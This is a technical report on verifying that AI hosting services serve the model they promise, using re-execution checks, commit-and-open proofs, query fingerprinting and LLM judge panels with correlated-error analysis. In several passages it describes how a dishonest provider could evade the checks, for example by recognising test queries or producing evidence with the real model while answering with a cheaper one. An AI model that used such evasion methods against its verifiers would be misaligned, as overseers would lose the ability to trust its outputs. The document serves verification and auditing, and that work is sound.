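For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average gap was 0.06 when an honest host ran the model with Hugging Face's software and the verifier used vLLM, but only 0.05 when a host used vLLM with 4-bit weights. A threshold of 0.055 would therefore flag the honest host and pass the one that had compressed the model. These averages leave out tokens that the verifier's sampling settings would have excluded. Counting those tokens helps tell the two hosts apart, because there were about five times as many with the 4-bit weights.

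Karvonen and colleagues removed the Hugging Face runs from their main set of honest examples. They argue that the user has to decide whether a difference between two implementations is acceptable noise. Even without those runs, the usual average could not detect the change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 until the host and verifier used the same GPUs and software. The insurer should therefore specify the GPUs and software in its contract and buy or rent a matching machine for its audits.

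Small edits to a reply are harder to catch than a change of model. If the host changes one payment in a 300-token summary, only a few tokens differ, and the average may hardly move. The insurer could instead flag any summary containing a token that its own sampling settings exclude as too improbable. But in honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, about four tokens in 10,000 met this description. If they occur independently, the rule would flag about 11% of honest 300-token summaries, or 1,100 a day. The stricter version of invariant B catches a changed payment without these false alarms.

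### Committing to the whole trace and opening parts of it

TOPLOC and Token-DiFR require the verifier to run the entire model, but commit-and-open methods let it recalculate only a few values. In these methods, the host commits to its trace, the full record of activations, before it knows which parts the verifier will inspect.

In the method of Anchuri and colleagues, the verifier starts with a randomly chosen value in the model's output. The host reveals that value, the values in the previous layer that fed into it, and the weights connecting them, each with evidence that it belongs to the published commitments. The verifier recalculates the chosen value from those inputs and weights. It then picks one of the previous layer's values at random and checks it the same way, repeating this until it reaches the prompt.

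Checking isolated values would be simpler but less effective. In the experiments, differences between models tended to appear only in the later layers, so a random check in an early layer would often miss them. A path always includes the output, where a false result must appear, and ends at the prompt, which the host cannot change.

Anchuri and colleagues show that this kind of check can miss a substituted model in two ways. The two models might give different outputs but have similar traces, or their traces might differ in places that the verifier does not sample. The chance of missing a substitution is at most the sum of these two probabilities, so if they are 1% and 2%, the verifier misses at most 3% of substitutions. In tests with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check never passed a model that behaved very differently from the promised one. The host can produce the evidence in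 milliseconds.

This guarantee covers only a host that runs a substantially different model. A host that subtly changes a language model's output might be very unlikely to be caught, and Anchuri and colleagues leave that problem open. They also propose a protocol for customers who can send a request to two servers, at least one of which is honest. If the servers disagree, the customer can identify the correct one in a number of steps that grows logarithmically with the model's size.

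Baser and colleagues check selected layers instead of paths. The host commits to the activations after each block of layers and publishes a 48-byte value. The verifier then chooses some layers and entries within them. For each entry, the host reveals the committed inputs, and the verifier recalculates the result from the weights it holds, allowing for small rounding differences.

If the verifier selects an altered layer with probability p, a fraction ρ of that layer's entries is wrong, and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching the host is at least about

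p × (1 - (1 - ρ)^k).

With p = 0.5, ρ = 0.1 and k = 20, this is about 44%. Compressing the whole model alters many layers, which gives the verifier more chances to detect the change.

For a 512-token reply from Llama-2-13B, the method added 98.6 milliseconds to about ten seconds of work by the host. The verifier needed 12 milliseconds and no GPU. The commitment and related evidence took 880 bytes, excluding the data for the recalculations. The method detected 90% of cases in which the host substituted 4-bit arithmetic and 99% of cases in which it skipped layers.

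These results depend on how the verifier chooses layers. In another test, the verifier always inspected the layers that seemed most important, and the host knew this. Every change the host made to other layers escaped detection, although only 4% altered the output. When the verifier chose at random, about 20% of changes escaped, but 11% both escaped and altered the output. Baser and colleagues therefore propose mixing the two rules, so that the host cannot count on any layer going unchecked. Their method also depends on a trusted setup, so the insurer has to trust whoever ran that setup.

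A host could still reconstruct a trace that passes a check of the layers. It could write a summary with a small model, run the promised model over that text and commit to the resulting trace, which would be genuine. The verifier therefore also has to check how the host chose each token, for example by using a shared seed.

| Method | What the host sends besides the text | What the verifier needs | Detection of 4-bit weights |
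|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Weights, GPU | 62% at standard limits, much better when fitted to the model |
| Token-DiFR | Nothing | Weights, GPU, shared seed | AUC 0.9993 with 300 tokens |
| Activation-DiFR | A few numbers for selected tokens | Weights, GPU | AUC 0.9997 with two tokens |
| TensorCommitments | 880 bytes per reply, plus data for the recalculations | Weights, no GPU | 90% |

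Token-DiFR is the best place for the insurer to start, because the host only has to accept a seed and use a known sampling program. If the insurer suspects the host is cheating on a small share of requests, it should also ask for activation fingerprints.

### Closed models

Customers of a closed model cannot use any method in the table on their own, because each requires the verifier to have the weights. The method of Anchuri and colleagues needs only a commitment to the weights, but every check reveals some of the weights, which a company that keeps its model secret is unlikely to accept.

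The provider can run these checks on its own traffic, which could have helped Anthropic catch its dropped-token fault in 2025. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a different sampling fault that affected 1% of tokens, and Token-DiFR detected it, although for one model they had to change how they combined the scores. Internal checks protect customers from a careless provider but not from a dishonest one. To check a dishonest provider, an independent auditor would need access to the weights and to a random sample of real requests with their seeds, and customers would have to trust the auditor's report.

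## Testing a served model with queries

A customer of a closed model can't re-run it, but can send it questions and compare the answers with those of a trusted copy. This requires no weights, no special hardware and no help from the provider. The procedure is as follows:

1. The auditor collects reference answers from a copy it trusts, usually the developer's own service.
2. It chooses test queries that different models tend to answer differently.
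3. It sends each query to the service many times, because a single random answer reveals little.
4. It calculates a distance between the two sets of answers.
5. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, which it sets by measuring honest services.
6. It repeats the test regularly, since a provider can switch models at any time, and collects new reference answers whenever the developer updates the model.

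The first step can go wrong when the auditor uses a service such as OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of many hosts. The reference answers may then come from several hosts. *KBF* (2026), which identifies models by the limits of their knowledge, fixes one host for each reference model and turns off automatic switching.

### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at choosing random numbers. When Tomáš Bruckner asked for a number between 1 and 100 in *One Token Is Enough*, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner uses these habits to fingerprint models. His test consists of 40 queries: ten tasks, such as naming a random city or flipping a coin, each in four languages. He sent each query to 165 models, usually 30 times per model, at a total cost of $34.44.

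To compare two models, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two distributions of answers and M is their average, the divergence is

½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where each sum runs over all the possible answers. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

Suppose the trusted copy answers a coin-flip query with "heads" 90% of the time, and the service does so 50% of the time. The average distribution is 70% heads and 30% tails. The first sum is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3), or about 0.168. The second is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3), or about 0.126. Averaging the two sums gives a divergence of about 0.147.

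One query is not enough to judge this result, because small samples differ by chance. When Bruckner split one model's answers into two halves, the median divergence between the halves on a single query was 0.075, compared with 0.489 between different models. The fingerprint test therefore averages the divergence over many queries.

Bruckner measured the test's error rates using 165 genuine trials, which compared two halves of the same model's answers, and 27,060 impostor trials, which compared one model's answers with another's for every ordered pair of models. The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the test wrongly rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors.

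| Different queries | Total questions, at 15 per query | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

An audit with 240 questions costs a few cents at most, but its error rate of 7.3% is too high to justify accusing a service of substituting another model. If 10 of 100 services do so, the full test catches about nine of them and also flags about seven honest services.

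Every impostor was a different model from the one claimed, so the trials do not measure how well the test detects a quantized copy of the claimed model. Bruckner also excluded models that always reason before answering, because their one-word answers come from a different process.

### The effect of serving software

In the genuine trials, both halves of the answers came from the same mix of hosts. A real auditor usually has to compare a host with the developer's service, which may use different chips and software. Bruckner could test this for 31 models that OpenRouter offered through more than one host.

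The median distance between two hosts of the same model was 0.227, compared with 0.140 for two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 for different models. The AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. In 10 of 34 pairs, the two hosts of one model were farther apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The greatest distance was 0.716, between Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of a small Llama model.

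Some of these hosts may have changed the model, but updated weights, permitted quantization or stored replies could also explain the difference. An auditor who sets the threshold using only the developer's service will therefore raise too many false alarms. The threshold should be based on several hosts the auditor has good reason to trust, although this makes small changes harder to detect.

### Tests that use whole replies

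Cai and colleagues compared several other tests in 2025. The simplest is to ask the model its name, but a provider can instruct any model to give the name the customer expects. Benchmark scores and classifiers trained on a model's writing style can detect when a very different model has been substituted. Neither works well against a quantized copy, because its text and scores are much like the original's.

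Some services also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. These contain much more information than the text, but Cai and colleagues found that ordinary differences between honest servers made them unreliable too.

A more general test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. The auditor chooses a score for how similar two replies are, and then calculates

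MMD² = (average similarity within the trusted replies) + (average similarity within the service's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

In the coin-flip example, let the similarity be 1 for matching answers and 0 otherwise. Two trusted answers match 82% of the time, two answers from the service match 50% of the time, and a trusted answer matches one from the service 50% of the time. MMD² is then 0.82 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.32. It would be zero if the distributions were identical.

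With enough samples, this test can detect a complete switch to a different model. But Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance when only 20% of the replies came from an 8-bit copy and the rest from the original.

### Substitution on some of the requests

Mixing in genuine replies makes a substitute much harder to detect. If the service in the coin-flip example sends only 20% of requests to the substitute, it answers "heads" 82% of the time, compared with 50% when the substitute handles every request. Its divergence from the trusted copy falls from 0.147 to about 0.010, far below the 0.075 that chance alone typically produces in Bruckner's samples. MMD² falls from 0.32 to 0.013.

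Both measures are roughly proportional to the square of the share of requests the substitute answers, so the auditor needs more samples as that share falls. Detecting a substitute that answers 10% of requests takes about 100 times as many samples as detecting one that answers all of them.

An auditor can do better by examining unusual replies one at a time, because a reply that the promised model would almost never write is evidence of substitution even among many genuine ones. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, run the service's replies through a local copy of the model and look at the text to which it assigns the lowest probability. They detected substitution when it affected 10% of requests, using a few hundred queries that cost a few cents and a few minutes of GPU time. All 26 honest services they tested met their false-alarm criterion, but with a sample this small, as many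 as about 11% of honest services could still fail it.

At least for open-weight models, this result weakens Cai and colleagues' conclusion that software-only tests are fundamentally unreliable. Customers of a closed model cannot use API-TAIL because the test requires the model's weights.

Other methods use only the replies to estimate the share of requests answered by a substitute model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests this on 16 models from ten families. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* can estimate the share only for substitutes whose reference answers the auditor has already collected. It also fixes the number of queries before the audit starts, because an auditor who kept sending queries until the result looked suspicious would eventually flag many honest services.

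### The same model at different hosts

OpenRouter tests the hosts it sends traffic to, which gives an idea of how much the same open-weight model can vary between hosts. Its tests include *GPQA Diamond*, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and *τ²-Bench*, which simulates an airline's support desk where the model has to follow a policy and use tools to change bookings.

In *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, Moustafa (2026) recorded the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 on 7 September 2026. The table shows six of the hosts and the bits per weight each declared.

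| Host | Declared precision | GPQA Diamond | Airline test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None declared | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| SiliconFlow | 8-bit | 90.0% | 75.4% |
| Reka AI | 4-bit | 89.1% | 75.4% |
| Sail Research | 4-bit | 70.8% | 75.2% |
| OpenInference | 8-bit | 70.5% | 70.8% |
| DigitalOcean | None declared | 75.3% | 58.4% |

DeepSeek's own score on the science questions is close to the 90.8% and 89.9% that OpenRouter's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* lists for two outside testers, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. DigitalOcean scored about 15 points lower on those questions and 23 points lower on the airline test.

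Most other hosts scored five to seven points below DeepSeek on the airline test. This gap is harder to interpret because OpenRouter includes hosts with as few as 45 graded tasks. A score of 75% on 45 tasks has a standard error of more than six points.

The airline scores also understate how badly a service can fail, because a model that does nothing passes the tasks in which the correct action is to refuse the customer's request.

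### Innocent reasons for a low score

The amount of compression that hosts declared explains little of the difference in their scores. Reka AI declared 4-bit weights and scored almost as well as DeepSeek on the science questions, while OpenInference declared less compressed 8-bit weights and had the lowest score.

DigitalOcean did much better with GLM 5.3 Flash, scoring 89.6% on the science questions, compared with 87.0% for the model's developer, Z.ai. A fault in how DigitalOcean served the DeepSeek model would explain its lower result with that model more easily than a general policy of cutting costs.

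One possible fault is the reasoning setting. When Moustafa asked each host for low, high and maximum reasoning effort, the setting seemed to make little difference at four hosts, including DigitalOcean. But this can't be the whole explanation, because GMICloud was also among the four and scored 89.0% on the science questions.

Tool use depends on the host's software as well as the model. The model writes a request to use a tool as marked-up text, which the software has to recognise and convert into a structured instruction. If the software misses the request, the customer receives the markup as an ordinary reply and the task fails. Moustafa found similar faults with images, where two hosts of one model never passed the images to it but reported that the requests had succeeded.

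EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* tests hosts of the Kimi K2 models by sending them the developer's own set of prompts and comparing their tool requests with those of the official service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* uses this test to find out why Kimi K2 handled tools worse in vLLM than in the official service, which had made thousands of tool requests without a formatting error. The fixes included updates to files published with the model, so an honest host with an older download could still fail the test.

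Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* identifies faults at the services that host models as the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for newer models. Clark (2025), in *Provider Variance*, reports that hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b differed greatly a week after its release, but that the differences had mostly disappeared by the following month. Clark, writing for OpenRouter, does not believe any of its hosts has ever lowered quality on purpose. OpenRouter has a commercial interest in saying so, but the narrowing gap supports the claim, since a host that was lowering quality to save money would have little reason to stop.

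The insurer should avoid a host that performs badly even if the cause is innocent. It can compare hosts by sending each one old claim files for which it already has correct summaries. If a good host gets 90% right, the insurer needs about 100 files per host for an 80% chance of noticing a drop to 75%, and about 700 for the same chance of noticing a drop to 85%.

### Why a pass says little about other requests

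A provider that recognises test queries can send only those to the promised model, and using more queries does not help.

Bruckner proposes making the queries hard to recognise. An auditor can word a request for a random colour in many ways and scatter such requests among ordinary traffic. But Bruckner has not yet tested whether the fingerprint survives rewording. The insurer would also struggle to hide 240 requests for a single word from the host, because its normal requests contain long claim files.

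The insurer could instead use real claim files as test queries. It would pick some of the day's requests at random, send them to a trusted service as well, and compare the replies. The host cannot prepare for this because any request might be sampled. However, the insurer then has only one long reply to each request, so it needs a test that works on ordinary text, and such tests often miss a quantized copy. For an open-weight model, re-running the request with a shared seed gives a much clearer result.

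### Committing before the check

A verifier can also stop a provider from treating tests differently by making it commit to evidence about every reply before the provider knows which ones will be checked. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) proposes such a scheme, which goes beyond testing from outside because it requires the provider's cooperation.

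Liu designed it to fix a weakness in an earlier scheme called SVIP. In SVIP, the verifier receives the reply before asking for a value derived from the model's activations, so a dishonest provider can write all its replies with a cheap model and run the promised one only when the verifier asks.

In Liu's scheme, the provider passes the activations at one layer through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that converts them into a long list of features, most of which are zero. For each token, the provider records the 32 strongest features. It puts these records in a Merkle tree and sends the root with the reply. After receiving the root, the verifier chooses some tokens at random and asks for their records.

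The verifier compares the features with reference values from 96 published prompts. It divides each difference by the amount that honest runs usually vary, then averages the results. For example, a feature with a reference value of 5.0, a typical variation of 0.5 and a recorded value of 5.4 contributes 0.8. The verifier rejects the reply if the average is above the highest score from a set of honest runs.

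Liu tested the scheme on Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 17 substitutes. Some were other models, and others had extra training to imitate the promised model's features. The scheme caught all 17. The closest imitation scored 4.19, above that model's threshold of 1.51. A check modelled on SVIP missed all 11 of the substitutes it was tested on. When the provider processed 32 requests together, the commitments added at most 2.1% to the running time.

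As with activation fingerprints, a provider can still write the reply with a cheaper model and use the promised one only to produce the evidence. Liu argues that the provider gains little by doing this, because it took 97% as long as honest service in the one setup tested. That argument has the same weaknesses here as for fingerprints.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Liu set the threshold at the highest score among the 112 honest runs for Qwen3-1.7B, so none of them could exceed it. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 2.6%, which would mean about eight false alarms in the insurer's 299 spot checks.

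Liu describes the guarantee as statistical, not cryptographic, and limits it to the substitutes tested. The tests did not include a quantized copy of the promised model, and the largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the insurer's. For a closed model, the provider would also have to publish the sparse autoencoder and the reference values, and an independent evaluator with access to the weights would have to confirm that both came from the advertised model.

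## Checking an output with several models

A summary from the promised model can still violate invariant C by containing statements that the claim file does not support. The insurer can ask another model to compare the summary with the file, but that model will sometimes be wrong too.

Ensemble checking can reveal such a mistake only when the models, or the runs of one model, give different answers. How often they differ depends on whether their mistakes share a cause.

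### Asking one model several times

The simplest method is to send the same request to one model several times. Because the model picks its tokens at random, its answers tend to vary when several seem about equally probable. Two methods from 2023 rely on this. Self-consistency takes the most common final answer among several replies. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, credit it with popularizing majority voting for language models. SelfCheckGPT, described in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), checks a reply for sentences that the model's other replies contradict.

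A program can easily compare ten settlement figures, but two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by comparing meanings. *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the calculation:

1. The verifier collects K replies to the same question.
2. A language model checks which replies imply each other. Two replies that each imply the other go into the same group.
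3. The number of replies in group k, divided by K, gives the group's share p_k.
4. The semantic entropy is −Σ p_k log p_k. It is zero when every reply falls into one group, and it rises as the replies spread over more groups.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of asking for the capital of Canada. If the replies are "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto", the Toronto group has a share of ½, Montreal and Vancouver have ¼ each, and the entropy is 1.5 bits. If the replies are "Ottawa", "Ottawa is the capital" and "It's Ottawa", they form one group and the entropy is zero, even though they are worded differently.

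Farquhar and colleagues say the method detects only confabulations, which are wrong answers that the model produces arbitrarily. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that a model may also repeat the same wrong answer every time, so the entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable. If the insurer's model misreads a smudged 1,240 as 1,740 in all ten runs, repeating the question will not reveal the error.

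### Errors that repeat

The benchmark *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gives an idea of how many errors repeat. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times.

The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. A correct answer to one test file is therefore weak evidence that a model will read a similar file correctly.

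Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on whole families came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and the other half came from questions it sometimes got right. Repeated sampling is good at finding the intermittent errors, but when a model always gets a question wrong, sampling can expose the failure only if the wrong answers differ from one another.

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, rarely got the same question right on some runs and wrong on others. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had been spread randomly over the questions, it would have got 16 replies in a row right only about 70% of the time (0.978^16), but it did so 92.4% of the time. Four runs of the same question were all wrong about 2.1% of the time and gave a mixture of right and wrong answers only about 0.4% of the time. For the much weaker GPT-6 Luna, the figures were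 14.6% and 24.5%. Asking again is therefore more useful with Luna than with Astra.

### Majority votes

Using different models should help with constant errors, because another model may not share them. In a judge panel, each model receives the summary and the claim file, then votes to accept or reject the summary. PoLL, an early version from 2024, replaced one large judge with several smaller ones from different developers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that PoLL did better than single large judges on six datasets.

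The theory behind such panels dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet studied majority votes. If each judge is right more than half the time and the judges err independently, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. For example, if five independent judges are each right 80% of the time, all five are right 32.8% of the time, exactly four 41.0%, and exactly three 20.5%, so the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

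Now suppose that all five judges fail together on 10% of the summaries, perhaps because they all misunderstand a common policy term. If each judge still has an overall accuracy of 80%, it must be right on 8/9 of the remaining summaries. The majority is right on 98.85% of those, which is 89.0% of the total. Adding judges that fail on the same 10% cannot raise the figure above 90%.

The shared errors affect unanimous verdicts even more. When five judges all agree, their verdict is wrong about one time in 1,000 if their errors are independent, but about one time in six with the shared errors.

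When one of the five judges makes a mistake by chance, the other four rarely make the same one, so the judges disagree and the insurer knows to look more closely. But if the mistake has a common cause, all five judges make it, and the insurer sees the same unanimous vote it would see for a correct verdict.

A simple majority also wastes information when some judges are much better than others. If one independent judge is right 90% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, their majority is right only 86.8% of the time, because the two weaker judges sometimes outvote the stronger one. Weighting the votes can correct this. The standard weight for a judge with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.20 for the strong judge and 0.85 for each of the others. The strong judge then always outvotes the other two, so accuracy rises to 90%. But these weights assume that the judges' errors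 are independent, and weighting cannot correct mistakes that all three judges make.

### The effective number of votes

One way to express the cost of shared errors is to calculate how many independent judges a panel is worth. Record each judge's verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let r be the average correlation of these errors over all pairs of judges. When all n judges have the same error rate, correlation multiplies the variance of their average error by 1 + (n − 1)r. The panel's average is then as noisy as that of

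n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. This is n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. In the example with five judges and 10% shared failures, r is 0.44 and the panel is worth 1.8 votes.

Kohli uses the same formula with different letters and measures correlation with the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation when errors are recorded as 0 and 1. The average over the 36 pairs in Kohli's panel of nine was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, any number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

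*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) explains that the formula describes averages of errors, not majority votes. The difference can be large. For example, three judges might each err on 20 of 100 summaries, with each pair erring together on 10. If all three err on the same 10 summaries, and each errs alone on 10 others, the majority is wrong 10 times. If each pair instead errs together on a separate set of 10, the three judges never all err on the same summary, but the majority is wrong 30 times.

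In both cases the correlation is 0.375 and the panel is equivalent to 1.7 independent votes, yet the majority is right on 90 summaries in one case and 70 in the other. The insurer should therefore measure the majority's accuracy directly, on old claim files for which it knows the right verdict.

Some panels hardly benefit from voting. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on the same trading predictions. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with the 64.9% expected if their errors had been independent.

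### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) report the largest survey of shared errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairs, each consisting of a résumé and a job description.

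Two good models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues counted how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On the leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be less independent judges. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same answer.

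Kohli's test is closer to the insurer's problem. Nine models from seven developers classified pairs of sentences by whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither, a task similar to checking a summary against a claim file. For each pair, Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, only 0.2 percentage points more often than the best single model. It would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently.

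Changing the prompt or the temperature barely affected the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased it, which left the panel equivalent to only 1.94 independent votes. People were sometimes almost evenly split on the answer, so some of the judges' "errors" are debatable. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

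In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when 15 models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often chose a different answer. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

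| Test | Models | Majority | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence support another? | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| The same task with other sentences | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two hypotheses fits better? | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two replies is better? | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The first four rows come from Kohli and the last from Manrique and colleagues. Voting is still useful when there is no set of questions with known answers, because nobody can identify the best model without one. The average model in the Colombian test was right about 75% of the time, and the average judge in the first row about 68%. The majority did better than a model picked at random in both cases. An insurer with no test files would therefore gain from a panel, while one with a few hundred old files could use them to find the best judge and might not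 need the others.

Manrique and colleagues blame the majority vote's poor result on correlated errors. The models' accuracy also matters, since the two weakest of the 15 were right less than 60% of the time and their votes counted as much as Gemini's.

### When every model is wrong

The 98.4% in the Colombian test suggests that a better way of choosing among the models could bring large gains. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, calculates the limit on such gains. If β is the fraction of questions that every model gets wrong, a method that selects one of their answers can be right at most 1 − β of the time.

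Chen measured β with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so β was 5.2% and the limit was 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%. Chen also fitted a statistical model to the correlations between every pair of models, and it predicted a β of only 2.3%. As in the example with three judges, correlations between pairs do not determine how often all the models fail together.

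The result depends strongly on the form of the question. At least one model correctly answered each of 79 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, every model failed on ten of the same questions, or 12.7%. With four options and many models, at least one model is likely to pick the right answer by luck. The 98.4% in the Colombian test is probably also partly due to luck, and it is weak evidence of how often 15 models would all fail on a legal question that requires a written answer. A verdict of "accept" or "reject" is even easier to guess than a choice among four options.

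Chen tested models from mid-2026, but Kelly and colleagues found shared failures in newer models too. On one spatial question, 15 of their 18 models failed the same variant. That variant had 78 failed runs, compared with 11 across the question's other three variants.

### Choosing judges that err differently

The insurer could pick judges that have a low correlation with each other. Turkmen and colleagues propose starting with the model whose answers carry the most information about the correct answer. The procedure then repeatedly adds the model that contributes the most new information, given the answers of those already chosen. It needs a set of questions with known answers to estimate how much information each model adds.

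On medical examination questions, the procedure selected a panel of five models from four developers. The panel's error rate was 16.3%, slightly lower than the 17.0% for a panel of the most accurate models and the roughly 16.9% for the best single model, GPT-5-chat. A simpler rule that selected models with dissimilar answers did worse, at around 17.3%, because it included models that were right only two thirds of the time.

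Chen found the same trade-off. Across all 455 three-model panels drawn from 15 models, the majority answer was on average two percentage points less accurate than the panel's best member on an easier set of questions, and ten points less accurate on a harder one. Combinations of different models of similar quality beat repeated answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 points on one benchmark. On mathematics problems the advantage was 2.0 points, which could have been due to chance.

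Picking judges from different companies is an even weaker remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a formula. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges have error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent, and up to 5% of the time if the better judge errs only where the other does. Using models from different families lowers the correlation between their errors (ρ) but doesn't change the product of their error rates (p₁p₂). Gorbett and colleagues used activation probes to read verdicts from 15 open-weight models. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate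 at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that rate rose slightly. The insurer would do better to look for accurate judges first and then use correlation to choose among them.

### Correcting for a shared bias

Another approach keeps the judges and tries to remove their shared errors from the scores. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each score reflects both the quality of the text and hidden influences that affect many judges, such as a preference for long answers. The method analyses which judges' scores move together across many texts, and separates links between particular judges from the few influences that affect the whole panel. It then treats one of those influences as quality and weights the judges by how closely their scores follow it.

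The method reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 26.8% in tests on 12 benchmarks. It works without the right answers, but it needs a way to separate quality from bias. By default, one version assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If length influences their scores more, the method will treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of texts rated by people when this assumption is in doubt.

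Kohli's results are less encouraging for weighting in general. Weighting the nine judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. A classic method that estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree lowered it to 70.7%, because judges that make the same mistakes appear to confirm each other. Across four datasets, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Kohli argues that CARE would meet the same limit, but did not test this.

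CARE can help when a bias affects some judges more than others. But if all the judges misread a policy term in the same way, no weighting of their scores can recover the correct reading.

### Asking the opposite question

Gorbett and colleagues describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The verifier pairs each claim with its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72, and asks two judges about each claim separately. If both judges accept both claims, they must share an error.

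Suppose two judges assess 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the verifier can be certain of six shared errors. In each of the other four, at least one judge has accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers show no sign of error.

In the tests, contradictions revealed 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. The insurer could try this on invariant C by asking whether the file supports "the claimant reported the theft within a week" and then "the claimant reported the theft after more than a week". The file may not give the date, in which case a judge should reject both claims, so the insurer would have to write the pairs carefully.

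### Referring disagreements to someone else

The insurer can also use disagreement within a panel to decide which summaries need another look. In Kohli's test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those. When they disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time.

If a person had settled all 681 disagreements correctly, only the 29 unanimous errors would have remained, compared with 280 errors under a simple majority vote. But the person would have had to review more than two thirds of the items. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so ordinary claim files would probably need fewer reviews.

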